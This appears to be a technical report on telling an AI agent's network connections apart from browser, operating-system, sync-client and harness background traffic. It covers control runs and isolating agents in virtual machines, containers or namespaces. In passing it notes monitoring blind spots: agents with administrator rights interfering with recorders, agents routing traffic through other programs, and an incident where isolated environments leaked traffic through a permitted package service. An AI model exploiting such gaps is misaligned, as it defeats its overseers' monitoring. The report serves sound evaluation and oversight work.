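# Attributing network connections to an AI agent rather than to background processes

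## Which connections have to be told apart

When an AI agent uses a computer, network attribution means working out which of the computer's connections the agent caused. An AI agent is a language model that acts through a program called a harness. The harness calls the model, carries out the actions the model picks, such as running a command or opening a web page, and passes the results back. The computer also sends a lot of traffic unrelated to the agent. For example, the browser refreshes its list of dangerous websites, the operating system checks for updates, and a file-storage client compares a folder with a server. A recording of the network traffic contains all of these connections mixed with the agent's.

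Evaluators need to separate an agent's connections from background traffic when they want to know which sites the agent relied on, or whether it contacted a host that its instructions ruled out. Some evaluators use the harness's records instead of network traffic. In *SCARVA* (2026), a study of agents that analyse software supply chains, a judging component uses tool-call records to help assess the analysing agent. These records cover web requests made through tools, but not anything a web page loaded automatically.

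Privacy auditors want to know what a product sends about its user. For *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of AI assistants built into browsers, the researchers had to sort the recorded flows by origin before they could analyse what the assistants collected. Company security teams need to find agents that staff run without permission, which is the subject of *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Incident investigators have the hardest job because they usually arrive afterwards and have to work from a capture that somebody else set up, with no way to repeat the events. They waste a week if they mistake a software update for data theft, and they miss the incident if they make the opposite mistake.

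### An example machine and its packet capture

Suppose a desktop virtual machine (a simulated computer running as a program on a real one) has a command-line agent, a client that synchronises one folder with online storage, and a Chromium browser (the open-source base of Google Chrome). Someone gives the agent twenty minutes to research online how ferry fares on a certain route have changed since 2015 and save its notes in the synchronised folder. A recorder on the machine's virtual network interface stores every packet. Recording at other points would capture somewhat different traffic.

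Packets are short blocks of data that carry the addresses of their sender and receiver. A connection, or flow, is an exchange of packets that share a protocol, a source address and port, and a destination address and port. A port is a number that distinguishes between exchanges happening at the same time on one computer. An entry for the example machine might record a TCP connection (TCP is the protocol under most web traffic) from 10.0.2.15 port 51544 to 203.0.113.20 port 443, starting 6 minutes 12 seconds into the run, with 3 kilobytes sent and 58 kilobytes received.

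The capture often contains a name as well. Before connecting to a site, a program usually has to look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. If the lookup is unencrypted, the name is readable in the capture. The connection itself nearly always uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" addresses. TLS hides the content, but the opening message usually includes the server's name unencrypted, because one address can host thousands of sites and the server needs the name to select the right one.

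Encryption does not hide the timing or volume of traffic either. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) collected traces from a range of agents and found that multi-step work with tools leaves recognisable patterns in both. A capture can therefore suggest that an agent is active in a given minute, but if the machine has forty connections open at the time, the pattern does not show which of them the agent caused.

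Packets don't identify the process that sent them. The operating system gives every running program a number, the process identifier, and keeps track of which process holds which port, but it never writes that number into a packet. The browser, a shell command and the sync client can all connect to port 443 at the same cloud provider, and their connections look much alike from outside the machine. An investigator who wants to identify the process has to record it on the machine. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes one tool for this, Sysmon, which runs on Windows and logs network connections and, when enabled, DNS lookups, together with the process that made them.

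A process log also doesn't record why a process made a connection. If the log shows that Chromium connected to a Google server, Chromium may have been updating a list, completing an address as the agent typed it, or loading a page the agent had asked for. Only the last two relate to the task.

### Four classes of connection

A direct connection is one that a tool or process opened because the agent started or instructed it. For example, if the agent uses curl, a command-line download program, to fetch the ferry company's price list, curl's connection to the company's server is direct. If the agent tells Chromium to open the same page, the connection to that server also counts as direct, because the agent named the destination.

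The page then makes Chromium fetch fonts from a second host and an advertising script from a third. These are triggered connections, which a web page, browser or system service opens because of something the agent did. The agent chose neither host, and the model may never receive any information about them.

Harness connections are those the agent product makes for itself, especially its calls to the model. Each time the agent needs a next step, the harness sends the conversation so far to the model provider's servers. These calls may be fairly easy to identify. *MINT* (2026), a study of generative AI traffic, compared a simple client calling a provider's API with the same prompt entered in a browser. The client used a single connection to the provider, with clearly separated stages, while the browser produced several flows at once and additional exchanges. A full agent harness does more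 than that client, so the single connection is a best case.

Harnesses also send data about their own activity. Both harnesses in *SCARVA*, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, send messages using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs and measurements, and the researchers collected these messages in their own monitoring environment. Someone reading a network capture could easily mistake a steady stream of small messages to an unfamiliar collector for the agent sending data somewhere.

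Background connections are those that would have occurred even if the agent had done nothing. In minute 3, for example, the sync client checks its server for changes, as it does all day. Other authors use the word "background" differently. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, a "background flow" comes from the background worker of the assistant's browser extension, so it belongs to the product being audited. In this report's terms, it is closer to a harness connection, and an auditor who subtracted it as noise would discard much of the evidence.

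### The counterfactual test

The definition of a background connection provides a test for any connection, which is whether it would have occurred without the task. Let T = 1 if a connection occurs in the run with the task, and N = 1 if it would occur on the same machine in the same twenty minutes without the task. If T = 1 and N = 0, the task caused the connection. If both are 1, the connection would have occurred anyway. The task can also prevent a connection (T = 0 and N = 1), for example when the agent closes the browser in minute 5 and a list update was due in minute 12.

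Nobody can observe both T and N for the same twenty minutes. The best available substitute is a control run, in which an identical machine runs for the same length of time without the task.

A second question, which process opened the connection, sounds similar but is much easier to answer from logs. The two questions often have the same answer, but in some cases on the example machine they do not.

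| Event on the example machine | Process that opens the connection | Would it occur without the task? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl downloads the price list | curl, started by the agent | No | Direct |
| The ferry page loads an advertising script | Chromium | No | Triggered |
| The agent's notes go up to online storage | Sync client | No | Triggered |
| The conversation goes to the model provider | Harness | No | Harness |
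| The harness looks for a newer version of itself | Harness | Yes, if the harness was open anyway | Harness |
| Chromium renews its list of dangerous sites | Chromium | Yes, if Chromium was open anyway | Background |
| The system clock synchronises | Time service | Yes | Background |

The agent wrote the notes to a folder, which needs no network, and a few seconds later the sync client, which the agent never started, uploaded them. Someone who followed only the agent's own processes would miss the upload, although it puts a copy of the notes on a server outside the machine. They could also make the opposite mistake and attribute the harness's update check to the agent, because the check comes from the agent product's own process even though it is unrelated to the task. The check fits the definitions of both harness and background traffic, and it seems simplest to leave it in the harness class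 and draw no conclusion about the agent from it.

Leith, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, recorded a real case of the same kind in *Web Browser Privacy* (2020). When Leith pasted a web address into Apple's Safari browser, the Mac consistently made an extra connection to an Apple configuration server. The connection came from a system process called com.apple.geod, not from Safari. It belongs to the operating system if connections are attributed by process, but to whoever pasted the address under the counterfactual test.

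Of the two tests, the counterfactual test better identifies which connections the task caused, and only it can define background traffic. But it includes too many connections to show what the agent decided. The advertising script's connections pass the test, yet it would be strange to report that the agent contacted an advertising company. Direct and triggered connections therefore need to be kept separate, even though both pass the test.

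The test also depends on how one describes a connection. If the agent tells the sync client to synchronise in minute 9, when the client would have done so by itself in minute 10, then "a synchronisation during the run" would have happened anyway, but "a synchronisation in minute 9" would not. The source port changes from one connection to the next and large services answer from many addresses, so a description that includes these details will almost never match exactly between two runs. But a description as loose as "some connection to Google" matches practically everything Chromium does.

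A single connection can also have two causes. Chromium's *Network Traffic Annotations*, the project's documentation on labelling requests in its source code, notes that requests from several sources sometimes merge into one connection. If a timer opened the connection and the agent's page then used it, the connection would have existed without the agent, but some of its bytes would not. An analyst then has to examine the individual requests or abstain, which means leaving the connection unattributed because the evidence fits more than one cause.

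### Leith's study of browser traffic

Most of the confusion on a desktop comes from the browser, because it does the agent's work and its own background tasks under the same name. In early 2020, Leith measured the background activity of six browsers: Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Brave, Microsoft Edge and Yandex Browser. The study was about privacy and did not involve agents, but its design suits this question well because each scenario adds one kind of activity to the previous one.

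Leith started each browser from a fresh installation and did only what the start-up windows required. He then pasted in the address of a plain test page with no embedded content, and afterwards closed and reopened the browser. In a separate test he left a freshly installed browser alone for about 24 hours, and in another he typed the test address by hand, as steadily as he could, instead of pasting it. He repeated every test several times on two MacBooks, with the browsers in their default settings.

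Leith put a proxy program, mitmdump, between the browser and the internet to read the encrypted content. When the browser opened a connection, the proxy answered in place of the real server and presented a certificate for that site. Leith had set the computer to trust the proxy's certificates, so the browser accepted it, and the proxy could decrypt what arrived, log it, and pass it on to the real server over a second connection. Chrome often tried to reach Google over QUIC, a newer protocol for which no decryption tools existed at the time, so Leith blocked QUIC with a firewall, which made Chrome fall back to TCP.

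These steps change what is being measured, so Leith compared the servers each browser contacted with and without the proxy. Only Firefox differed, and only slightly. Without the proxy, it made extra connections to a service that reports whether certificates are still valid. The difference hardly matters for a privacy study, but it means that an inventory of background connections made by interception can miss some of them.

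Chrome sent traffic before anyone had clicked on its first window, and made a larger batch of connections after the click. Leith's annex to *Web Browser Privacy* lists the requests. Chrome checked for and downloaded a set of Google's extensions, including Docs, Sheets, Gmail and an 839-kilobyte one for casting to a television. It fetched field-trial settings and components, and sent requests to three nonsense names such as "moaytrx". It also fetched its first copy of the Safe Browsing list, Google's list of phishing and malware pages, in a 5.65-megabyte response. During the idle day, the same request to the same server returned about 1 kilobyte, so an analyst who looked only at volume would probably not guess that both responses came from the same service.

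The other scenarios separated the browsers more clearly.

| Browser (early 2020) | After pasting the address | When typing it instead | Left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Sends the address to Google's autocomplete service, then loads the page | 19 requests to Google | Safe Browsing and field-trial settings about every 30 minutes; one other service about hourly; extension updates at most every 5 hours |
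| Firefox | Nothing extra | 4 requests to Google | Safe Browsing about every 30 minutes; tracker lists about hourly |
| Safari | One extra connection, by a system process | 32 requests to Google and Apple | Safe Browsing about every 30 minutes |
| Brave | Nothing extra | None | Safe Browsing about every 30 minutes; updates and usage reports less often |
| Edge | Sends the address to Bing and to SmartScreen, Microsoft's anti-phishing service | Autocomplete requests as well | One Microsoft server about every 30 minutes, two more about hourly |
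| Yandex | Sends the address to Yandex and the text of the page to its translation service | Autocomplete requests as well | Two servers about every 10 minutes, others every 30 to 60 |

The difference between pasting and typing matters for agents, because an agent can either give the browser a complete address or operate the screen and enter the address key by key. On Leith's figures, typing the address in Chrome would add 19 requests to Google for one visit to an empty page. These are all triggered connections, and none would show that the agent had used Google.

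Reopening a browser mostly produced a subset of the connections made at its first start. Among the exceptions, Firefox sent usage data on closing through a separate helper process called pingsender. On reopening, Safari itself sent nothing, but a related Mac process contacted iCloud for a bookmark-syncing service that Leith had never switched on. A search for connections made "by Firefox" or "by Safari" would miss both.

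### What later sources add

The browser versions Leith tested are more than six years old, and a journal version, *Web Browser Privacy* (2021), which covered five browsers on desktop and mobile, is not much newer. The figures still show which kinds of traffic to look for, but any given number needs to be measured again.

About a year after Leith's report, a Brave employee named Sampson ran a similar comparison on Windows 10. *Comparing the Network Behavior of Popular Browsers on First-Run* covers the ten minutes from each browser's first launch and counts 70 requests from Brave, 91 from Chrome and 2,799 from Firefox. The ranking deserves suspicion because Brave published it about its own product and its competitors. Of the Firefox requests, 2,648 went to a single Mozilla server for settings files, presumably over far fewer connections. Sampson also typed and pasted text into the address bar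 in the ninth minute, so Chrome's 91 requests include some triggered by that input as well as start-up traffic.

Sampson confirmed that Firefox's pingsender helper sent three more reports after he closed the browser. If an agent closes the browser at the end of its task and the recording stops in the same second, the recording will miss this traffic. If the recording continues for another minute, it will include the traffic even though no browser is running.

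Chromium looks up the three nonsense names to detect networks that answer lookups of nonexistent names with an advertising page, because this affects how the address bar handles single words. According to Verisign (2020), which operates some of the root servers at the top of the DNS, Chromium makes up three names of 7 to 15 random letters and tries to load them at every start and whenever the machine's network address or DNS settings change. On 13 May 2020, such lookups seem to have made up 45.80% of the traffic at one root server. Verisign remarked that in almost any other circumstances the traffic would be indistinguishable from a denial-of-service attack. On a single machine, the lookups resemble those of malware that looks up random names to find its controller.

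According to Slashdot's *Chromium Cleans Up Its Act*, the project then changed the code in Chromium 87, and queries to the root servers fell from peaks of about 143 billion a day to about 84 billion. Techzine's *Chromium streamlined its code and Root DNS traffic plummeted* adds that the team disabled the test on Android. Desktop browsers still ran it at that point, since Sampson found three random names each from Chrome 89 and from a Brave version of the same period. Starting a 2026 build on a test machine and reading its DNS lookups will show whether it still sends such names.

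*Network Traffic Annotations* is probably the best guide to the current state of Chromium, because Chromium's developers have to keep it up to date. Each annotation in the source code lists the component that sends the request, what triggers it, what data it carries and where it goes. The trigger listed in one Safe Browsing annotation is "On a timer, approximately every 30 minutes", which agrees with what Leith measured from outside. For the online spell-checker, the trigger is a user typing into a text field or asking for a correction. Chromium does not send the annotations with the request, so an analyst can use them to find out what could have produced a connection, but not what did.

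The most recent measurement is in *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (Conwill, Levis Scheirer and Scheirer, 2025), a study of user control over software. The researchers recorded network traffic on two identical laptops, one running Windows and the other Ubuntu Linux, during an idle hour with only the recorder running, and then during an idle hour with Chrome, Firefox or Brave open. The paper counts "contacts" with each organisation, which are not necessarily connections, and totals only data transfers above 1,000 bytes, to exclude messages that merely keep a connection alive.

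Chrome contacted Google 995 times in an hour on Ubuntu and 436 times on Windows while nobody was using it. On Ubuntu, Brave sent 59,078 bytes to Amazon servers, while Chrome sent 6,916 bytes to Google. This seems at odds with Brave's reputation for little background traffic, though neither figure shows what the data was.

To remove the operating system's share, Conwill and colleagues listed every IP address that the bare system had contacted in its idle hour and deleted those addresses from the browser recordings. They acknowledge that this did not work very well, because new addresses belonging to the same organisations kept appearing. On Windows, 105,322 bytes to Microsoft remained in the Chrome recording after the deletion, nearly as much as the 116,733 bytes of the entire idle hour. On Ubuntu, the bare system had made 63 contacts with Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. In the hour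 with Chrome open, 4,277 remained after the deletion, all at addresses that had not appeared in the idle hour. Chrome has no obvious reason to contact Canonical, and the paper marks such contacts as suspected background traffic. A package update may have run during that hour. An analyst who trusted the deletion would have attributed thousands of contacts to the browser.

### The operating system and the sync client

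In the same recordings, Windows made 648 contacts with Microsoft during its idle hour, 213 with Akamai, a company that delivers content for others, and a few with Google and Cloudflare. Ubuntu contacted only Canonical and the university whose Wi-Fi the laptop was on, with no transfer above 1,000 bytes to either. Having fewer background connections to separate from the agent's is a decent reason to run agent evaluations on a plain Linux installation whenever the task allows it.

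Encrypted recordings do not show what the Windows contacts were for, but the usual reasons for such contacts are well known. Operating systems check for their own updates, and Windows also checks for updates to its malware scanner and bundled apps. They report usage and errors. They synchronise the clock through the Network Time Protocol, whose small packets on port 123 are among the easiest background traffic to recognise. Many also fetch a test page periodically to check whether the network works.

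Certificate checks can be either background or triggered traffic. A browser can download lists of revoked certificates in bulk at intervals, which is background traffic. The browser or operating system can also check with a certificate's issuer that it is still valid when somebody connects to the site that uses it. If the agent opens the ferry company's page and a lookup at a certificate authority follows half a second later, the lookup is triggered traffic, even though the authority's host has no visible link to the ferry company.

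File synchronisation also mixes background connections with ones the agent causes. A typical client keeps a connection open so that the server can announce changes, checks for changes at intervals, and uploads any local file that changes. The first two happen regardless of what the agent does, but the uploads depend on what it saves and often go to the same hosts. Neither Leith nor Conwill and colleagues measured a sync client, and the intervals differ between products, so anyone with a client on the test machine needs to measure its intervals. It is easier to remove the client for the test, unless the evaluation is meant to cover what happens to the agent's files.

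### Timers, start-ups and responses to use

For telling connections apart, what triggered them matters more than which service produced them. The trigger can be a timer, a program starting, or someone using the program.

Connections made on a timer appear in some runs and not others by chance. If a service connects every P minutes and a run of L minutes starts at a random point in that cycle, the chance of catching at least one connection is L/P, as long as L is shorter than P. For the twenty-minute task, the chance is 20/30, or about 67%, for the Safe Browsing list, which updates every 30 minutes. It is 33% for an hourly check and about 7% for an extension update every five hours. A single twenty-minute control run therefore has a one in three chance of missing the Safe Browsing update, and if the task run happens to contain it, the update looks like something the agent caused. The extension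 update is a worse problem, because most control runs will miss it and a task run will eventually include it.

The formula assumes that each run starts at a random point in the timer's cycle. If every run starts by restoring the same saved machine state, the timers may start at the same point each time, and a connection then appears in nearly all runs or almost none. This makes runs easier to compare, but a thirty-minute timer that always fires in minute 25 will go unnoticed until a task runs that long.

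Start-up traffic is more regular and comes in a burst, but it is hard to attribute. If Chromium was open before the task, its start-up requests fall outside the run. If the agent opens Chromium, the whole burst, including list downloads and extension checks, counts as triggered because it would not have occurred without the task. Comparison with a control run in which nobody opens the browser will make all of those requests look specific to the task. That is correct by the counterfactual test, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know which sites the agent visited to find ferry fares.

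Software makes some connections automatically in response to the agent's actions, such as autocomplete requests, a phishing check on the page just opened, or the upload of a saved file. These connections follow the agent's actions within seconds and don't appear in an idle control run, so their timing is quite strong evidence that the agent triggered them. Timing can't show that the agent meant to contact those hosts, and in most cases it didn't.

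Connections to the same service can fall into different groups. IronFox OSS's *Network Connections*, a small Firefox-based browser project's list of its own traffic, lists Safe Browsing requests at every launch and every 30 minutes after that. If the agent opens such a browser on the example machine in minute 2, the request in minute 2 is triggered, and the next one, in minute 32, falls after the end of the run. If the browser has been open since the morning, a request in minute 2 is background, even though it has the same process, the same server name and about the same number of bytes.

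## Running the agent alone in a virtual machine, container or network namespace

An evaluator can give the agent its own environment, with a network interface that no other software uses, and record only the traffic on that interface. Everything in the recording then comes from inside the environment, so the evaluator doesn't have to filter out background connections from outside it.

Clausen, Flood and Aspinall (2020) wanted reliably labelled traffic for testing intrusion detectors. In *Traffic Generation using Containerization for Machine Learning*, they argued that an ordinary PC's background traffic is often hard, and sometimes impossible, to separate from the rest afterwards. They therefore ran each application in its own container, a lightweight isolated environment, and labelled all of the container's traffic as that application's.

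The reasoning holds only if no software outside the environment uses the interface and the agent cannot cause traffic elsewhere. Otherwise, other software's connections would count as the agent's, or the recording would miss traffic the agent caused. A private interface meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because an agent can get another program on the same computer to make a connection for it, sometimes by accident.

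Even when both conditions hold, isolation can trace a connection only to the environment, not to the agent itself. The harness's usage reports, requests from the advertising script on the ferry company's page and the system's clock checks all leave through the same interface as the agent's own downloads.

### Setting up a run

The agent can also do the ferry task in a virtual machine. The physical computer is the host and the virtual machine is the guest. The evaluator first builds a minimal image, a file that holds the guest's operating system and programs. The task needs a shell, the harness and Chromium, but no mail program or office suite. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents rebuild missing features of web applications, fixes each application to one version of its source code and checks that the image reproduces it. Fixing the browser and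 harness versions in the same way prevents an update from changing the traffic halfway through a series of runs.

The evaluator then turns off services that connect on their own, such as automatic updates, usage reporting, file synchronisation and the harness's version check. Some of this traffic will remain because products don't let users disable all of it, but control runs can help to subtract it. A list of the disabled services is useful because disabling each one makes the machine less like an ordinary one.

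Next, the evaluator saves a snapshot, a copy of the machine's state that every run starts from. If the snapshot covers only the disk, each run begins with a boot, which causes a burst of address requests, clock checks and connectivity tests. A snapshot that includes memory avoids the boot, but the guest's clock may resume at the time the snapshot was saved. When the clock then jumps forward, overdue scheduled jobs may all start at once. In both cases, it makes sense to wait a few minutes before giving the agent its prompt.

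The guest gets one virtual interface with a private address, such as 10.0.2.15 in the earlier example, and a firewall rule blocks traffic between the guest and other guests. Packets bound for the internet go through network address translation (NAT), in which the host replaces the private address with its own. The recorder runs on the host's side of the virtual interface, where packets still carry the private address and the agent can't ordinarily stop the recorder or edit its files.

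*ConCap* (2025), a system for generating attack traffic in containers, has a similar arrangement, with the recorder in a second container that shares the target's network. Its example configuration keeps only packets between one attacker and one target. That works when the experimenter knows both addresses in advance, but an agent may contact any address, and such a filter would drop the connections to unexpected ones, which are the most interesting. It is safer to record all traffic on the interface, because even a filter for the guest's IPv4 address would miss connections over IPv6.

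One recording can cover several runs. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) left one capture running and split it afterwards by each run's start and end times. Where two recorders had overlapped, they removed the byte-identical packets. They also repeated runs in which the recorder had stored nothing. Empty files are worth checking for, because a failed recording looks the same as an agent that made no connections.

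The guest should also have its own DNS resolver, which answers only the guest's name lookups. The resolver's log then lists the names the guest looked up and the addresses it received, and the resolver's cache can start empty each time. The log matters most for content-delivery networks, which serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* names such connections using the Windows DNS cache, which keeps names for only one to five minutes, while a log keeps them permanently. But browsers can encrypt their lookups and send them to an outside resolver, so the evaluator has to turn that feature off or block it.

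Clocks need attention because the capture's timestamps come from the host and the harness's come from the guest. If the two differ by two seconds, a connection can appear to precede the tool call that caused it. The evaluator can measure the difference at the start and end of the run and interpolate. If the guest is d₀ seconds behind at the start of a run of L minutes and d₁ seconds behind at the end, the correction at minute t is

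d(t) = d₀ + (d₁ − d₀) × t/L.

If the guest's clock is 0.2 seconds behind at the start of the twenty-minute run and 1.4 seconds behind at the end, an event the guest logged ten minutes in needs a correction of 0.8 seconds. This calculation assumes the clock drifts steadily, so it will be wrong if a time service resets the clock during the run.

Kim and colleagues also shift the application's clock by a constant amount, so that it starts each replay at the same recorded date and time and then runs at normal speed. This suits applications that run locally, but on a machine that visits live websites, a false date could make valid certificates look expired or not yet valid and break the connections.

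The evaluator starts the recorder, lets the guest settle, starts the harness with the ferry prompt and notes the time. After the agent finishes, the recorder runs for another minute or two to catch late traffic, such as the reports Firefox sends on closing. The evaluator then copies the logs out and restores the snapshot to remove cookies, cached pages and downloaded lists, which would otherwise change the next run's traffic.

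### Where to record

The capture point, where a recorder collects traffic, can be the virtual interface or another place, such as inside the guest. A recorder inside the guest can also capture loopback traffic, which programs on the same machine send to each other and which never reaches the virtual interface. It can run alongside a log of which process opened each connection, but an agent with administrator rights can interfere with the recorder.

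The choice of network interface can determine whether a recording captures any of the relevant traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded exchanges between one user and a model at the client's network interface. In their multi-agent runs, all the agents used a model hosted on the same server, so they recorded on the loopback interface that faced a proxy. Recording on the server's external interface would presumably have missed those model calls.

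A decrypting proxy like Leith's gives the most detail, since it can log full web addresses, but it covers only the programs that use it. Clock synchronization usually bypasses a web proxy, as do command-line tools that ignore the proxy setting.

A gateway is the router through which several machines reach the internet. Recording connections there is convenient for a company because it requires no changes to the machines. However, traffic usually reaches the gateway after the host has translated its guests' addresses. The host and all of its guests then appear under one address, so isolating the agent no longer helps to attribute its connections.

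### What the environment shares with the host

*Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (Gurramkonda, Malla and colleagues, 2026) explains that a virtual machine imitates hardware and runs its own complete operating system, whereas a container isolates processes but uses the host's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware and the network.

Linux containers rely on namespaces, kernel features that give a group of processes a separate view of some resource. A network namespace gives the group its own interfaces, addresses and routes. *An Open Platform to Teach How the Internet Practically Works* (2019) uses these features to build a small internet for students, with containers as the devices and virtual Ethernet links as the cables. An evaluator can also run the agent in a network namespace without the rest of a container. The agent then has its own interface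 but still shares the host's files and many of its local services.

| | Virtual machine | Container | Network namespace alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Its own | The host's | The host's |
| Files and local services | Its own, except for shared folders | Its own, except for what the evaluator connects to it | The host's |
| DNS resolver | Its own settings, which often point to a forwarder on the host | Often a forwarder supplied by the container software | The host's settings, unless the evaluator replaces them |
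| Proxy | Its own settings | May receive the host's settings | Inherits the settings of the shell that starts it |
| Address translation | Usually on the host | Usually on the host | Usually on the host |
| Clock | Its own | The host's | The host's |
| Background traffic inside | Everything the guest's system and programs send | Little, if the image is minimal | Mostly that of the processes started in it |

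The choice often depends on the last row. Isolation removes the host's background traffic from the capture, but a Windows guest's own updates, error reports and browser services still use the same private interface as the agent. There is no reason to expect less of this background traffic than Conwill and colleagues recorded on their idle Windows laptop.

Containers usually have much less background traffic. Clausen and colleagues point out that common base images, such as Alpine Linux, run very few background processes. The host manages the clock, and nothing in a bare container needs to check for system updates. If the evaluator installs Chromium in the container, however, Chromium adds its own background traffic. The kernel may also send a few packets to configure the interface and find neighbours on the network, even when no program is running.

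A bare network namespace has the least background traffic, but it is also the easiest to get wrong because it shares files and services with the host. Suppose the ferry agent runs in a namespace while Chromium is already open on the host under the same profile. When the agent starts Chromium with the ferry company's address, the new process can find the open browser and pass the address to it through a local socket, a channel between programs on one machine. The page then loads through the host's interface, and the namespace's capture contains nothing. Name lookups can also bypass the capture on Linux systems where programs send them to a resolver service through a local socket.

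A container or virtual machine with its own files prevents this mistake, but it can recur if the host and guest share folders. If the sync client runs on the host and watches a folder that the guest also uses, it uploads the agent's notes to online storage from the host's address. To record the upload, the evaluator has to put the client in the guest or add a second recorder on the host.

Docker, the most common container software, can also give several containers the same network interface and address, as Clausen and colleagues mention. This is useful for adding a recorder, but if a second application shares the address, the address no longer identifies the agent's container.

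Gurramkonda and colleagues describe containers inside a virtual machine as a practical compromise between efficiency and isolation. This setup lets the evaluator give the browser and the command-line tools separate containers and addresses, while a guest kernel sits between the agent and the host. But the host's process records show little of what runs in a guest, so an evaluator who wants process records has to collect them inside the guest. For example, the Windows detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* misses agents inside WSL 2, which runs Linux in a small virtual machine on Windows.

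### One namespace for each agent run

Network namespaces use so few resources that an evaluator can create one for every run. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a dataset published in October 2026. The dataset covers three command-line harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, in five combinations with different models. The agents ran on two cloud servers and did 20 kinds of task, from fixing bugs and answering questions to attacking a deliberately vulnerable web shop.

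For each task instance, the collection system prepared a workspace in a separate network namespace, passed the prompt to the agent and started it. The system used tcpdump to record every packet in and out, and kept a session log with the time of each model call, tool call and result. Because each instance had its own namespace, tasks could run at the same time without their traffic mixing.

The collection produced 3,114 episodes (complete runs) and 276,417 flows, or about 89 flows per episode. Episodes averaged about 40 flows when the agent worked on code and data, and about 219 when it operated web applications and other services. A number of connections that is normal for one kind of task could therefore look alarming for another.

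Li and colleagues then split each capture into steps, based on when the session log shows the agent starting a new action, such as a search or a piece of code. Connections often stay open across several steps, so the researchers assigned each packet to a step individually. This is a sensible way to match traffic to actions, but it relies on timing alone. If the harness sends a usage report while the agent is fetching a page, the report's packets are assigned to the page-fetching step. The namespace identifies which run a packet belongs to, and the timestamp shows what the agent was doing at that moment, but that action may not have caused the packet.

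A clean namespace also contains a lot of harness traffic. Communication with the model's servers made up 58.60% of the traffic in general question answering and 57.44% in tasks that assessed scientific evidence. An evaluator who knows the model provider's hosts can filter out most of this traffic by destination, as long as none of the agent's tools connect to the same hosts.

### Putting the browser in its own service

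With a single private interface, the agent's shell commands and the browser's page loads share one address. Kim and colleagues avoid this by running the browser in a separate environment from the agent's shell and file tools. Their agents edit an incomplete web application while comparing it with a working version, which runs in the browser's environment and whose source code the agents must not see.

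When the agent clicks a button, a small client in its environment sends the instruction to a helper program on port 7788. The helper operates the browser and returns a text description of the page. Kim and colleagues call these messages control traffic. The browser's own connections to either version of the application are application traffic.

The browser must connect to the agent's environment to load the version that the agent is editing. The network filter therefore allows packets back from that environment only as replies on a connection that the browser opened. The agent's tools cannot directly open a connection to the working application.

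Kim and colleagues built this to stop agents from copying the reference application, but it would also help with the ferry task. If the browser ran in its own container, a curl request for a price list would come from the agent's address, and the request for the ferry page would come from the browser's. The control messages would show when the agent asked for each page. The addresses would distinguish advertising scripts from shell commands, but the page, its scripts and the browser's list updates would still share the browser's address.

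After each action, the helper waits for the page to finish reacting, which it judges by whether no tracked requests are outstanding and the page has stayed unchanged for 400 milliseconds. It waits at most ten seconds. An evaluator could use the same rule to estimate when a click has stopped triggering connections, though it would work poorly on pages that contact their server continuously.

This separation makes the setup less realistic, because a browser in another environment no longer shares files with the agent's shell. It also isn't a strong security boundary. Kim and colleagues state that they did not design it as a general-purpose sandbox for hostile code.

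### Work done on other servers

Recording every packet that leaves the agent's environment still misses work that other machines do for the agent. Li and colleagues found a common case in Claude Code, which passes web searches to the model's servers, so the local traffic during a search consists mainly of communication with those servers. When Claude Code fetches a specific page, it does so from the local machine, so DNS lookups and download connections also appear.

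If the ferry agent searches for old fares in this way, the capture will not show which search engine answered or which sites supplied the results. The agent could quote a newspaper's 2015 fare table without the machine connecting to the newspaper's site. If the agent typed the same search into Chromium, the capture would show a connection to the search engine. A missing connection to a site is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't use the site's content, unless the evaluator knows that all of the agent's search tools run locally.

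Searches were the most frequent type of action in both of the dataset's information-gathering scenarios, at 33.46% of actions in general question answering and 42.75% in evidence assessment. Those figures don't distinguish searches on the model provider's servers from local ones, so the share missing from the captures may be smaller. The harness's session log is the best place to look for the missing searches, although it contains only what the provider returns.

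Sometimes the whole agent runs outside the user's machine. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives the example of GitHub's cloud coding agent, which edits files and runs tests in a cloud environment and leaves no footprint on the user's laptop. The study also describes services that resell many companies' models through one address, so a traffic capture shows the reseller, whichever model the agent uses. An agent that calls a model on the same machine needs no external connection for those calls. An investigator who finds no traffic to a known model provider therefore can't conclude that no agent was active.

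### Shared proxies and other intermediaries

A proxy shared by several environments opens its own connections to the outside, so websites and any recorder beyond it receive the proxy's address instead of the agent's. The proxy may also reuse one outside connection for several clients. A recorder between the agent and the proxy still identifies the agent, but it lists the proxy as the destination of every connection. The proxy often looks up site names itself, which leaves the guest's resolver log nearly empty.

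To reach an encrypted site through a proxy, a client usually first sends the proxy the site's name. If the link to the proxy is unencrypted, the name is readable in the capture. Otherwise, the evaluator needs the proxy's log, with a separate login or port for each environment so that the entries can't get mixed up. Running one proxy per environment is simpler.

Package servers and caches raise the same problem because they also make connections for a machine that may have no other route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in the July 2026 incident, traffic from environments meant to be isolated left through an internal package service they were permitted to use. An evaluator should therefore treat every permitted intermediary as part of the environment's boundary and record what it sends onward.

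### Differences from an ordinary machine

Measures that make a capture easier to read also make the machine less like the one being studied. Removing the sync client from the ferry machine stops the upload of the agent's notes, and turning off Safe Browsing removes the checks that follow some page visits. Isolated test networks may also lack ordinary faults. Clausen and colleagues mention congestion delays, dropped connections and out-of-order packets, all of which affect how services respond.

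*ConCap* tests how much isolation changes traffic by running ten network activities on two physical machines and again in containers. Each activity produced the same number of flows in both settings, but only three produced the same number of packets. A file transfer with curl used two flows in each setting, but took 4,910 packets on the physical machines and 1,675 in the containers.

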